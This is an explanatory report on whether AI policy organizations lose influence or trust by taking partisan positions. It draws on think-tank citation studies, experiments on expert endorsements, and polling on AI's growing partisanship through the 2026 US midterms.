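House committees cited think tanks aligned with the majority more often, whichever party was in charge. In the Senate, only the change for left-leaning think tanks was large enough to distinguish from chance. For non-ideological think tanks, the estimates show no clear gain or loss in either chamber. An aligned group can therefore expect committees to use its work more after its party wins and less after it loses, while a neutral group may have a steadier audience.

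Think tanks themselves were even more divided. Among 51,704 citations from one think tank's documents to another's, citations within the same ideological camp were about five times as common as citations between left and right. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another roughly ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning think tanks cited their own side a little more than twice as often as they cited the left. There were more left-leaning think tanks to cite (72, compared with 49 right-leaning ones), but that imbalance is much too small to explain the difference by itself.

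The division grew over the two decades, mainly because left-leaning think tanks increasingly cited each other. Kim and colleagues link this to the spread of new advocacy organizations and single-issue groups on the left. Right-leaning think tanks showed no clear trend toward citing their own side, and their citations of the left rose slightly from a low level.

Rich argued in *War of Ideas* that liberal and mainstream foundations were preoccupied with neutrality and avoided grants that seemed too political, while conservative foundations openly backed conservative ideas. A research director at a progressive think tank told him that groups on the left had to present themselves to foundations as neutral. In 2002, 12 progressive foundations gave policy institutes about $38 million, compared with about $29 million from 12 conservative ones, yet Rich believed conservatives were winning the contest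 over ideas.

His comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness. Conservative foundations also paid for general running costs and supported think tanks that could move from one issue to another as Congress did, while liberal foundations preferred to fund particular projects. But together with the citation data, the comparison suggests that a group can satisfy its donors' wish for neutrality and still have few readers on the other side.

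Kim and colleagues found that left-leaning and right-leaning think tanks both cited their own side less when the citing and cited documents each referred to at least one scientific publication than when neither did. The difference was larger for right-leaning think tanks. It was also larger when the documents drew on science that other researchers had cited heavily.

However, the two sides turned to non-ideological organizations such as RAND and the National Bureau of Economic Research, and did not necessarily cite each other more. For instance, a progressive think tank and a conservative one might both use RAND's estimate of how many AI developers a bill would cover and still ignore each other's work. Non-ideological groups seem to serve as a shared source for both sides, a role that a partisan group can't easily fill even if its work is well researched.

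Think tanks that relied on science in a larger share of their documents received more citations from other think tanks, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for age, revenue, location and number of documents published. This pattern did not differ significantly between left-leaning, right-leaning and non-ideological think tanks, so a group that has taken a side still has reason to do careful research.

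All these results are associations, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Science may reduce division, or less divisive topics may attract more scientific work. Their method also records who cited whom but not how the citing document used the research, so a conservative report that cites a progressive one to attack it counts as an exchange between the two sides.

### Donors as a separate source of distrust

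A think tank that sides with neither party can still seem biased because of who funds it. *Restoring Trust in the Think Tank Sector*, a Quincy Institute policy brief on money and conflicts of interest, cites a 2018 poll in which only 20 percent of Americans trusted what think tanks say. The brief attributes this largely to cynicism about financial motives. It also cites a 2020 report by Ben Freeman, who co-wrote the brief, which found that nearly a quarter of the top American think tanks did not publicly disclose their donors.

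The examples come from both sides of politics. The Heritage Foundation received at least $5.8 million from a Korean weapons manufacturer between 2007 and 2015, and Heritage experts promoted the company's autonomous weapons system. In 2019, leaked documents revealed that the United Arab Emirates had funded the Center for American Progress. This raised questions about whether the money had affected the center's response to the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The center later ended the arrangement.

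American law did not require think tanks to publish their donors, but congressional rules expanded in January 2021 required witnesses to report grants from foreign sources over the previous 24 months. Witnesses also had to disclose whether they were a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to act in another's interest, of any organization with a stake in the hearing. Think tanks that disclosed their donors voluntarily varied in how much detail they gave. The Center for Global Development published the exact sum from each donor, while the Center for Strategic and International Studies grouped donors into broad bands, the highest starting at $500,000.

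The brief recommends fuller disclosure to restore trust but doesn't test whether it works. Disclosure could lower trust in a group if it revealed a conflict of interest nobody had suspected. It could also make an adviser's goals clearer and so give a legislator reason to discount the advice. An AI policy group that takes money from a developer, or from a donor who wants strict regulation, has this problem even if it briefs both parties equally.

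### What would happen if a group changed its strategy?

Think tanks and their donors chose how neutral to be, so these studies can't easily separate the effect of neutrality from that of other differences between organizations. Heritage and RAND, for example, differ in their topics, staff, funding and relations with government as well as in their politics. Officials may cite RAND partly because they commissioned its research, which has little to do with how the public sees its ideology. An AI safety group would not automatically gain Heritage's allies by becoming openly partisan, or RAND's government contracts by renouncing advocacy.

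Alignment with a party can increase that party's use of a group's work, particularly in speeches and when the party controls the House. Good research seems to preserve some reach across parties, though often through non-ideological organizations. Think tank staff seem to value quality more than neutrality. For *Think Tanks and credibility construction* (2024), On Think Tanks asked 18 people at a conference to choose the three most important sources of credibility with policymakers, and 89 percent included research quality. Public communication came second, and independence and political neutrality came third. The sample was tiny and contained no policymakers, who may care less about quality than researchers hope.

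For the group studying the frontier AI bill, the choice between neutrality and open advocacy depends on how it most wants its work to be used. If it wants the sponsor to quote its report on the Senate floor, a known leaning may do little harm and could even help. If it wants committee staff from both parties to rely on its estimate of the bill's costs, it has more reason to protect a reputation for neutrality.

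## Do experts lose trust when they take a side?

Experiments can isolate the effect of taking a side because researchers choose at random who learns that an expert has taken one. Studies of existing think tanks can't do this. The experts in these experiments recommended a policy, revealed a political identity or endorsed a candidate. Recommending a policy usually did little to reduce trust in them. Endorsing a presidential candidate greatly reduced trust among the other candidate's supporters and increased it very little among anyone else. The group studying the frontier AI bill faces roughly the same distinction between endorsing the bill and campaigning for its sponsor.

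### Recommending a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked more than 1,200 American adults to read the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. One of the researchers describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. The posts ranged from giving information to endorsing specific policies, according to Climate Access' *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists*.

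In the study Kotcher and colleagues published in 2017, five of the six posts did no harm to Wilson's credibility or that of his colleagues, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*. The exception was a post supporting nuclear power, as Alabrese, Capozza and Garg note in *Politicized Scientists* (2024). Wilson endorsed more than one specific policy across the six posts, so endorsing a specific policy can't have been enough to damage his credibility. Perhaps readers disliked nuclear power, or didn't expect a climate scientist to support it, but one post isn't enough to tell which. An AI policy group might similarly lose no credibility by endorsing incident reporting but lose a good deal by endorsing preemption.

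The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to treat them as permission to say anything they liked, according to the press release *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017). A small loss of trust would also be hard to detect, because only about 200 people read each post if Kotcher's team divided the respondents evenly. The respondents read just one post, by a man they had never heard of, whereas a real advocate repeats the message for years.

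### Revealing a political identity

Alabrese and colleagues examined Twitter posts by 97,737 American academics between 2016 and 2022. They found that 44 percent had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7 percent of other American users.

To measure how expressing political views affects a scientist's credibility, the researchers showed 1,704 Americans profiles of five invented scientists. The profiles varied at random in gender, field, seniority and university. Each also had a Twitter biography and a real tweet that made the scientist seem politically neutral, or a moderate or strong supporter of one party. Respondents rated each scientist's credibility from 0 to 10. The table compares these ratings with those for the neutral scientist. It counts respondents who lean toward a party as supporters of that party.

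| Scientist's apparent politics | All respondents | Democratic respondents | Republican respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong Democrat** | 11% lower | about the same | 26% lower |
| **Moderate Democrat** | 7% lower | about the same | 16% lower |
| **Moderate Republican** | 9% lower | 18% lower | 3% higher |
| **Strong Republican** | 39% lower | 60% lower | 12% lower |

On average, respondents trusted the neutral scientist most, and they trusted the others less the more partisan they were. They were also 42 percent less willing to read an opinion piece by the strong Republican than one by the neutral scientist, and about 11 percent less willing to read one by the strong Democrat. A second experiment with 2,000 people gave almost the same results. The much larger drop for strong Republicans is harder to interpret, because each political profile used one fixed biography and tweet, and respondents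 may have objected to the content of that tweet.

Alabrese and colleagues found no sign that respondents were more forgiving when the tweet was about the scientist's field, though they hadn't designed the experiment to test this.

A further test is more worrying for neutral groups. Each respondent saw one more profile, of an economist who posted either about economic theory or about new research on how certain policies harm migrants' health. Even when the biography gave no hint of a party, Democrats found the economist with the migration research 8.6 percent more credible than the theorist, and Republicans found them 12 percent less credible. The Republican penalty grew by another 5 percent when the biography included the phrase "advocate for equality" and shrank by 5 percent when it said "proud patriot."

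Experts can therefore lose trust when their research favors one side, even if they never endorse anything. If the parties had already divided over the frontier AI bill, a group could publish an accurate estimate of the bill's benefits and still lose credibility with its opponents. Staying neutral would only prevent the additional loss of trust from appearing to belong to a party.

Experts may also overestimate that penalty. Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists from around the world to guess how much trust a scientist loses by expressing political opinions on social media. The average guess was 30 percent, but the experiment had found an average loss of about 17 percent. A group that relies on its researchers' instincts may be more cautious than necessary.

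### Endorsing a candidate

The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden before the 2020 presidential election. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment, run in the summer of 2021, on the effect of learning about the endorsement. Zhang recruited 4,260 American adults and gave half of them a summary of the endorsement with a screenshot of the original. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. He then compared the answers of the 3,885 people who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

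Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less. Their belief that it was well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and their belief that it was unbiased fell by 0.63. Biden supporters' opinion of the journal's knowledge rose by 0.11, and their opinion of its impartiality did not clearly change. Among people who had not read about the endorsement, Trump supporters rated *Nature*'s knowledge 0.39 standard deviations lower than Biden supporters did. The endorsement made that gap about three and a half times as large.

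Zhang also measured behavior by offering everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants, from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news websites. Among Trump supporters, 37 percent of those who had not read about the endorsement asked for the *Nature* article, compared with about 23 percent of those who had. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, so these people were turning down information that could have affected their health.

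Zhang found no clear evidence that the endorsement changed views of whether Biden or Trump would handle the pandemic better or make better use of science, the two subjects the editorial had emphasized. He ran the experiment after the election, so he couldn't measure its effect on votes. His results suggest that an expert body's prestige does little to help a candidate, but they don't apply to the money and organizing that an electoral group can provide.

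Trump supporters who read about *Nature*'s endorsement also rated American scientists in general 0.13 standard deviations lower for knowledge and 0.16 lower for impartiality. This fits Rich's conclusion that openly ideological think tanks had damaged the credibility of experts as a whole, but Zhang doubts that the effect extends far beyond famous journals. Readers may treat *Nature* as representing all of science, but few would see a small AI institute as representing its whole field.

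Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been sure that *Nature* had made one. People seem to have learned something about the journal and adjusted their opinion of it. If so, a first endorsement would be riskiest for a group with a strong reputation for neutrality and less risky for one that everyone already considers partisan.

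*Presidential Candidate Endorsements by Scientific Journals Decrease Trust in Science* (Syropoulos et al., 2026) extended this work with three experiments and 6,281 participants. According to Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, participants read a neutral description of a journal, and some also read excerpts from what it had published about the 2020 or 2024 election. The excerpts lowered trust in science among both moderates and conservatives but changed it little among liberals. Zhang had excluded people who preferred neither candidate, so he could not have detected an effect on them.

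Zhang explains the contrast with Kotcher's results using a scale that Donner proposed. As scientists make more value judgments and rely more on a personal worldview, they move up the scale and risk alienating more people. Supporting a policy is lower on the scale than telling people how to vote. But Kotcher's team tested an individual in 2014, and Zhang tested a famous institution during a pandemic, so the endorsement may not explain the whole difference. Zhang also leaves open whether *Nature* would have lost as much trust if it had criticized Trump without endorsing Biden. AI policy groups often face a similar choice, since they can attack one party's AI policy and stay out of the election.

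### When others call an expert partisan

Experts can also come to be seen as partisan without endorsing anyone. Organizers of the 2017 March for Science called it political but not partisan. Pielke cites a survey of 110 scientists who took part, in which about 72 percent were Democrats and one was a Republican. He also cites a study in which liberals viewed scientists more favorably after the march and conservatives viewed them less favorably.

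Opponents can encourage this by telling people that a source is biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested such warnings on 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. The source in their experiment was a chatbot, not a policy group, so the results are only suggestive here. Each participant held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change the participant's mind in a short conversation.

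Some participants saw no warning beforehand. Others read either a general statement that AI systems can be biased or a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. A final group also read about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. All of this information was true.

With no warning, participants' agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40 percent). The warning about training data alone cut persuasion by 23 percent. The general statement about bias had no detectable effect, so participants evidently cared which side the bias favored.

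ChatGPT kept more than two-thirds of its persuasive effect after the strongest warning, and participants who saw that warning wrote and argued more. If people react to policy groups in the same way, a group that opponents link to one party can still persuade some members of the other, but it has to work harder. The group's own restraint offers limited protection against being linked to a party, since opponents can point to the political donations of its leaders or funders.

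### What people say they want from scientists

People can object to a journal's endorsement and still want scientists to take part in policymaking. Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* and found that, in most countries, most people trusted scientists and agreed that scientists should engage more in society and policymaking. This gives AI experts some reason to speak up, but it doesn't settle how they should do so, because briefing a minister and campaigning for a law are both ways of engaging in policymaking.

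*An anchor in troubled times* reports that 81 percent of German respondents in April 2020 agreed that political decisions about the coronavirus should be based on science, but Germans were more divided over whether scientists should get involved in politics. In the United States, the division partly follows party lines. Pielke cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 88 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans expressed confidence in scientists, and Republicans were far more likely to oppose an active role for scientists in policymaking. An American expert may therefore annoy some Republicans by recommending a policy, whatever it is.

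### Would officials and their staff react the same way?

Most of these experiments tested members of the public, who read about an expert once and gave their opinion minutes later. AI policy groups mainly want to influence officials and their staff, who may deal with the same group for years.

Familiarity could reduce the trust a group loses by taking a side. A committee aide usually knows what a group wants before it endorses anything, and Zhang found that an endorsement did less damage when people expected it. Aides can also compare a group's past advice with what happened later. The congressional staff in the Public Affairs Council's survey trusted trade associations about as much as think tanks. However, if an AI group endorses a candidate and the rival wins, the rival's staff will probably remember the endorsement, even if voters soon forget it. Zhang questioned his participants only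 once, so his results can't show how long the distrust lasts, even among ordinary voters.

Journalists are the closest thing to a professional audience in these studies, because they choose which experts to quote. Alabrese and colleagues showed 135 journalists from several countries a neutral scientist, a strong Democrat and a strong Republican. The journalists rated the Republican 33 percent less credible than the neutral scientist and the Democrat 5 percent less credible, though the 5 percent difference was too small to distinguish from chance. But 62 percent of the journalists were liberal. Liberal journalists marked the Republican down by 42 to 56 percent, depending on the question, and conservative journalists marked the Democrat down by 18 to 28 percent, so working with experts evidently did not remove the partisan reaction. The journalists still said they were willing to contact scientists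 with known political views. An official might likewise discount a group's advice but still agree to meet with the group.

Pielke gives an example of how experts who take a side may lose the trust of politicians. In the early 1980s, Frank Press was president of the US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government. President Ronald Reagan had proposed a missile defense system called "Star Wars," and the Academy never studied whether it would work. Press later told Pielke that about 60 percent of the Academy's members had signed a petition against the system. He believed that politicians would then have dismissed any Academy report on it, even one by a balanced committee.

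This is one man's recollection, and the Academy never tested his belief by publishing a report. But the institution still lost a chance to advise, even though the signers acted as individuals. Pielke argues that taking sides generally hurts institutions more than individuals, because an institution's authority depends on serving everyone. An AI policy group could face the same problem if most of its researchers signed an open letter against a bill that Congress later asked the group to assess.

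*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, a study by researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, followed a panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025. The panel viewed AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because respondents thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. But opinions of AI scientists were less politicized, so experiments about climate change and COVID-19 may exaggerate what an AI group would lose by recommending a policy. Endorsing a candidate could be riskier, since it would be more surprising to people who don't yet associate AI experts with a party.

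## Has AI become a partisan issue?

An issue is party-coded when voters and officials read a position on it as a sign of party loyalty. Gun control is party-coded in the United States, where most people can guess a politician's party from her view of it. AI was not party-coded when states began to regulate it around 2019. By late 2026, national party leaders had taken visibly different positions, and voters strongly disagreed about which leaders to trust with AI. But majorities in both parties still told pollsters that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

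### How a new issue becomes partisan

Legislators have no party line to follow on an unfamiliar issue, so they look for something familiar in it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines this process for AI through a survey of state legislators and four case studies of AI regulation that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. It identifies four "partisan triggers", or features of a proposal that can set off partisan conflict: how supporters define the problem, which policy tools they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which policy area the bill becomes attached to.

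| Trigger | Helped keep both parties on board | Tended to divide them |
|---|---|---|
| **Problem definition** | Secrecy about how software works, privacy, unknown risks | Racial bias |
| **Policy tools** | Notice, consent, public access to information | Stronger regulation, larger government |
| **Stakeholders** | Academics, established industries that AI threatens | Business groups facing civil rights groups |
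| **Policy area** | Government's own use of AI | Regulation of private insurance |

These features often occur together. If supporters describe hiring software as racially biased, civil rights groups are likely to testify for the bill and business groups against it, and legislators can then vote as they usually do on civil rights. Complaining instead that nobody can inspect the software revives fewer old disputes.

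AI fits into many policy areas, so advocates have some choice about which one to use. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping. A subsystem is the set of people, institutions and ideas that usually dominate a policy area. The sponsor of the frontier AI bill, for example, could present incident reporting as a matter of national security or of consumer protection. The reporting duty might be identical either way, but the choice would affect which committees and witnesses were involved and which party loyalties mattered. The preemption clause would raise a much older argument about the authority of the states.

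### What state legislators wanted

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states took part in their survey. Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no statistically significant difference between the parties. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

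The parties disagreed more about what government should do. Republicans were about 31 percentage points less supportive of increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans wanted less formal oversight. The gap between the parties also varied by how AI was used. Half of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. For personalized recommendations, such as those on social media, 53 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans thought so.

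The legislators also ranked seven kinds of stakeholder by how important it was to listen to them. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. Democrats ranked academics slightly higher than Republicans did on AI policy in general, but not on specific questions. Both parties placed academics second on average for ethical and social questions, and third for security and economic competitiveness. This is encouraging for technocratic groups, though the survey put academic researchers and think tanks in one category. A legislator who had a university computer scientist in mind might feel differently about an AI safety institute.

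Only about 2 percent of the legislators replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The sample contained roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the survey could easily have missed a party gap of less than about 18 points. No legislators from California or Texas took part. The survey also ended before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, at a time when most legislators had heard much less about AI from their party leaders or anyone else.

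### How Idaho reached a unanimous vote

In 2019, Idaho became the first state to pass a law on AI in pretrial risk assessment, in which software estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. House Bill 118 required evidence that these tools were free of racial bias. At the committee hearing, supporters argued that the tools could introduce such bias, while one representative denied that they had it. A speaker for the state's criminal defense lawyers called the bias a theoretical problem and said it mattered more that the existing bail system unfairly favored defendants with money.

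The bill's Republican sponsor, Chaney, and his allies then argued instead that nobody could tell how much weight a tool gave to each factor, and that companies were withholding this information as trade secrets. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, which interested legislators who had opposed the bill. The committee narrowly approved the bill, and Chaney agreed to amendments. The final version dropped the requirement about bias and gave the public access to all documents about the tools, with no exception for trade secrets. Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

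The supporters won those votes partly by dropping a requirement to show that risk assessment tools were unbiased, though the law did allow anyone to inspect them. They also had help from the head of the American Bail Coalition, who played a central part in drafting and amending the bill. The coalition represents bail insurance companies, which stood to lose money if courts used risk assessment to release more people without bail. A change of wording alone might not have persuaded so many Republicans.

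Agreement on a mild rule may not extend to a stronger one. In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and a Republican representative defended it as a minimal burden, but a small bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

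Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the earlier agreement was a "pseudo-consensus." Democrats may have seen notice and consent as a step toward stronger rules, and Republicans as a way to avoid them. If the same is true of the frontier AI bill, bipartisan votes for incident reporting would be weak evidence of how the parties would vote on limits to what developers may build.

### Two bills in Colorado

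Colorado passed two AI laws a year apart, one on a party-line vote and the other with some Republican support.

| | Insurance pricing (2021) | Facial recognition (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| **Main requirement** | Insurers test their own systems and report the results | Police and public schools pause new purchases |
| **Academic witnesses** | None | Six, all in favor |
| **Other supporters** | Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups | The police chiefs' association encouraged a pause |
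| **Witnesses against or seeking major changes** | Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two agents | An industry association and the developer Clearview AI |
| **Republicans** | United against | Divided |

Jacobson and colleagues think the academics' presence may help to explain the vote by winning over some Republicans, and the survey gives this some support. But the bills also differed in other ways. The insurance bill imposed duties on private companies, and many of their associations opposed it. The facial recognition bill restricted public bodies, and its only opponents in the hearings were from the technology's own industry, which had less experience of lobbying. Debate about the insurance bill centered on discrimination, which was only one of several concerns about facial recognition. With only two bills to compare, nobody can separate the effect of the academics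 from these other differences.

The six academics all supported the bill, so they were not neutral advisers who only describe options. If they did help, the case suggests that Republicans will listen to experts who argue for a regulation, at least when the experts come from universities. The study also covers only bills that became law, so it leaves out any that divided the parties too badly to pass, regardless of who testified.

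### How party leaders moved apart

Both parties took part in the early federal debate, and AI caucuses formed in the House in 2017 and the Senate in 2019. The parties split most clearly over President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The administration later dropped the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

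Federal preemption of state AI laws divided Republicans. In 2025, House Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Preemption became closely associated with him, even though almost every Republican senator had voted against a version of it five months earlier. Republicans who disagree with Trump about preemption are therefore not necessarily opposing their party.

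Data centers followed a different course. After the state elections of November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Josh Hawley and some other Republicans had expressed concern about the spread of data centers and its effect on electricity rates, despite the administration's enthusiasm for building them. By August 2026, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026), candidates in both parties were trying to distance themselves from projects that their own leaders had courted for years. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, who had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development," announced a halt to new permits. Trump kept defending the industry, according to Levy's Associated Press article *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (2026).

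Democrats had fewer reasons than Republicans to hesitate. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that Democrats united around the issue of data centers about a year before the midterms, while a growing number of Republicans switched sides abruptly as opposition grew. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms.

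On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax," according to an ABC News report in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The accord let Republicans say they took AI risks seriously while opposing new laws. It also made a vote for a binding law easier to interpret as a vote against the president's approach, even if the law required much the same things.

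### Do voters follow their leaders?

An elite cue is a party leader's signal to supporters about what position to take. Such cues might turn a technical subject into a partisan one, as may have happened with vaccines. American opinions of vaccines divided along party lines during the 2010s, and researchers disagree about why. Republicans and Democrats may have reacted differently to the same misinformation, or they may have heard different things from their leaders.

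*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tests these explanations in an experiment. American adults read about a new vaccine. Some read misinformation about it, and others read the misinformation followed by a correction from Democratic or Republican leaders. The misinformation made people think the vaccine more harmful, and this effect did not clearly differ between the parties. The correction reassured people only if it came from their own party's leaders, which was equally true of Democrats and Republicans.

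If people react to AI the same way, an accurate rebuttal of a false claim about the frontier AI bill may have little effect on Republicans until a Republican leader repeats the rebuttal. But the experiment compared party leaders only with each other, not with a neutral expert, so it can't show how well an independent institute would have done.

Republican opinion on data centers suggests that party cues should not be given too much weight. In Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), the share of Republicans who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 39 percent in February and March to 54 percent in June and July, even though the president was promoting AI construction throughout. Republican voters may ignore a cue about a building that could affect their own water supply or electricity bill, but still follow one about a computation threshold they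 have never thought about.

### What voters of each party think

Whether the public looks divided over AI depends on what pollsters ask. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) includes a question on whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better or worse than Trump, but other questions in Annenberg's surveys concern AI itself. The Pulse of NH reports on an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll about specific risks. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, on reviewing advanced models before their release.

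| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's effect on the US will be negative over ten years** | 41% | 36% | 5 | Annenberg, summer |
| **Government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release** | 76% | 64% | 12 | AI Policy Institute |
| **Oppose new data centers in their area** | 69% | 54% | 15 | Annenberg, summer |
| **High risk that AI will cause human extinction** | 40% | 24% | 16 | ABC/Post/Ipsos |
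| **Government has done too little to regulate AI** | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg, summer |
| **High risk that AI will increase economic inequality** | 66% | 36% | 30 | ABC/Post/Ipsos |
| **Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump** | 73% | 8% | 65 | Annenberg, spring |

The pollsters used different samples and wording, so small differences between rows mean little. The AI Policy Institute, which wants stricter regulation, also chose which questions to ask. Still, the gap on trust in politicians is about three times as large as the gap on whether government has done enough. A Republican can want stricter AI rules and still prefer that Trump write them. If she later learns that Democrats wrote a bill she likes, her opinion of them may affect her support more than the bill's contents do.

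Even on trust, AI regulation was less divisive than the other policies Annenberg asked about. The party gap was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. In each party, 22 percent thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI regulation, compared with 6 or 7 percent on immigration. Annenberg's researchers suggest that AI may still be too new to have established party lines. But they asked this question in February and March 2026, before most of the campaign and the White House accord.

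The large gap between the parties on economic inequality fits the theory of partisan triggers, because they have argued about inequality for generations. Majorities of both parties saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make decisions without AI, an issue with no such history. A group that wants support from both parties may therefore be more successful if it discusses hacking or loss of control rather than the distribution of wealth. But that choice would leave out a concern that two-thirds of Democrats share.

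As of spring, preemption had not become a partisan issue among voters. In an Annenberg survey, 57 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans said the federal government should take the lead in regulating AI. Fifteen percent of each party preferred the states, and about a third of all respondents weren't sure. People who prefer federal leadership don't necessarily want Congress to cancel state laws. With so many undecided, party leaders may still be able to shape opinion.

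Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in spring and summer. Opposition to local data centers rose by about 12 points, while the share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI barely changed. Opposition increased in both parties, and the gap between them narrowed from 18 points to 15. People can evidently become much more concerned about part of an issue without dividing further by party.

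Other polls had similar results. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports equal concern among Republicans and Democrats but different views on regulation. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), a survey of competitive states and districts, found broad bipartisan agreement that the federal government should play an active role in regulating AI. The state legislators of 2021 similarly agreed that AI needed attention but differed over how much government should do.

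### Why the exit poll cannot show that AI moved votes

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. Nazzaro and Frazin report that in NBC News's exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. These voters, 56 percent of the total, favored Democrats by 65 percent to 33, but this doesn't necessarily mean that opposition to AI helped to elect Democrats.

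An exit poll can't show how people would have voted if nobody had campaigned on data centers. Voters could also call several issues important, and nearly nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, according to *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*, a Reuters report in The Standard. An October NBC poll asked for the single most important issue, and only 3 percent chose AI data centers, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

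*Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that Democrats led on every issue except immigration. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump and reports that most voters said his tariffs had hurt the economy and military action against Iran was the wrong decision. Someone who voted Democratic for those reasons could also have told a pollster that data centers were a major factor.

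The Democratic wave doesn't explain the whole difference. KJZZ's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups* (2026) gives Democrats a lead of 19 points among women and 2 points among men, which implies a national lead of about 11 points. Among voters who called data centers crucial or a major factor, Democrats led by 32 points, so the remaining voters must have favored Republicans by roughly 16 points.

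But they could have done so even if data centers changed no votes. Suppose 55 of every 100 voters had already decided to vote Democratic and 44 Republican. If about two-thirds of those Democrats and two-fifths of those Republicans called data centers an important factor, the exit poll would show the same 56 percent, with the same 65–33 split. Democrats did feel more strongly about data centers before the election. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans strongly opposed new ones in their area. Some voters may also have come to care about the issue because their preferred candidate talked about it.

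CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed local data centers backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed them but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. NBC and CBS were probably reporting on the same interviews, because the research company SSRS conducted the exit polls for a consortium that included major television networks and the Associated Press. The two reports should therefore not be counted as independent polls.

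The strongest evidence of an effect on votes comes from a separate August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, which its researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Opponents of data centers favored Democratic House candidates over Republicans by 48 percent to 25. They remained more likely to support Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey recorded opinions of data centers and voting intentions at the same time, so it can't show which came first. People who had lost confidence in Trump over prices might have turned against both Republicans and data centers.

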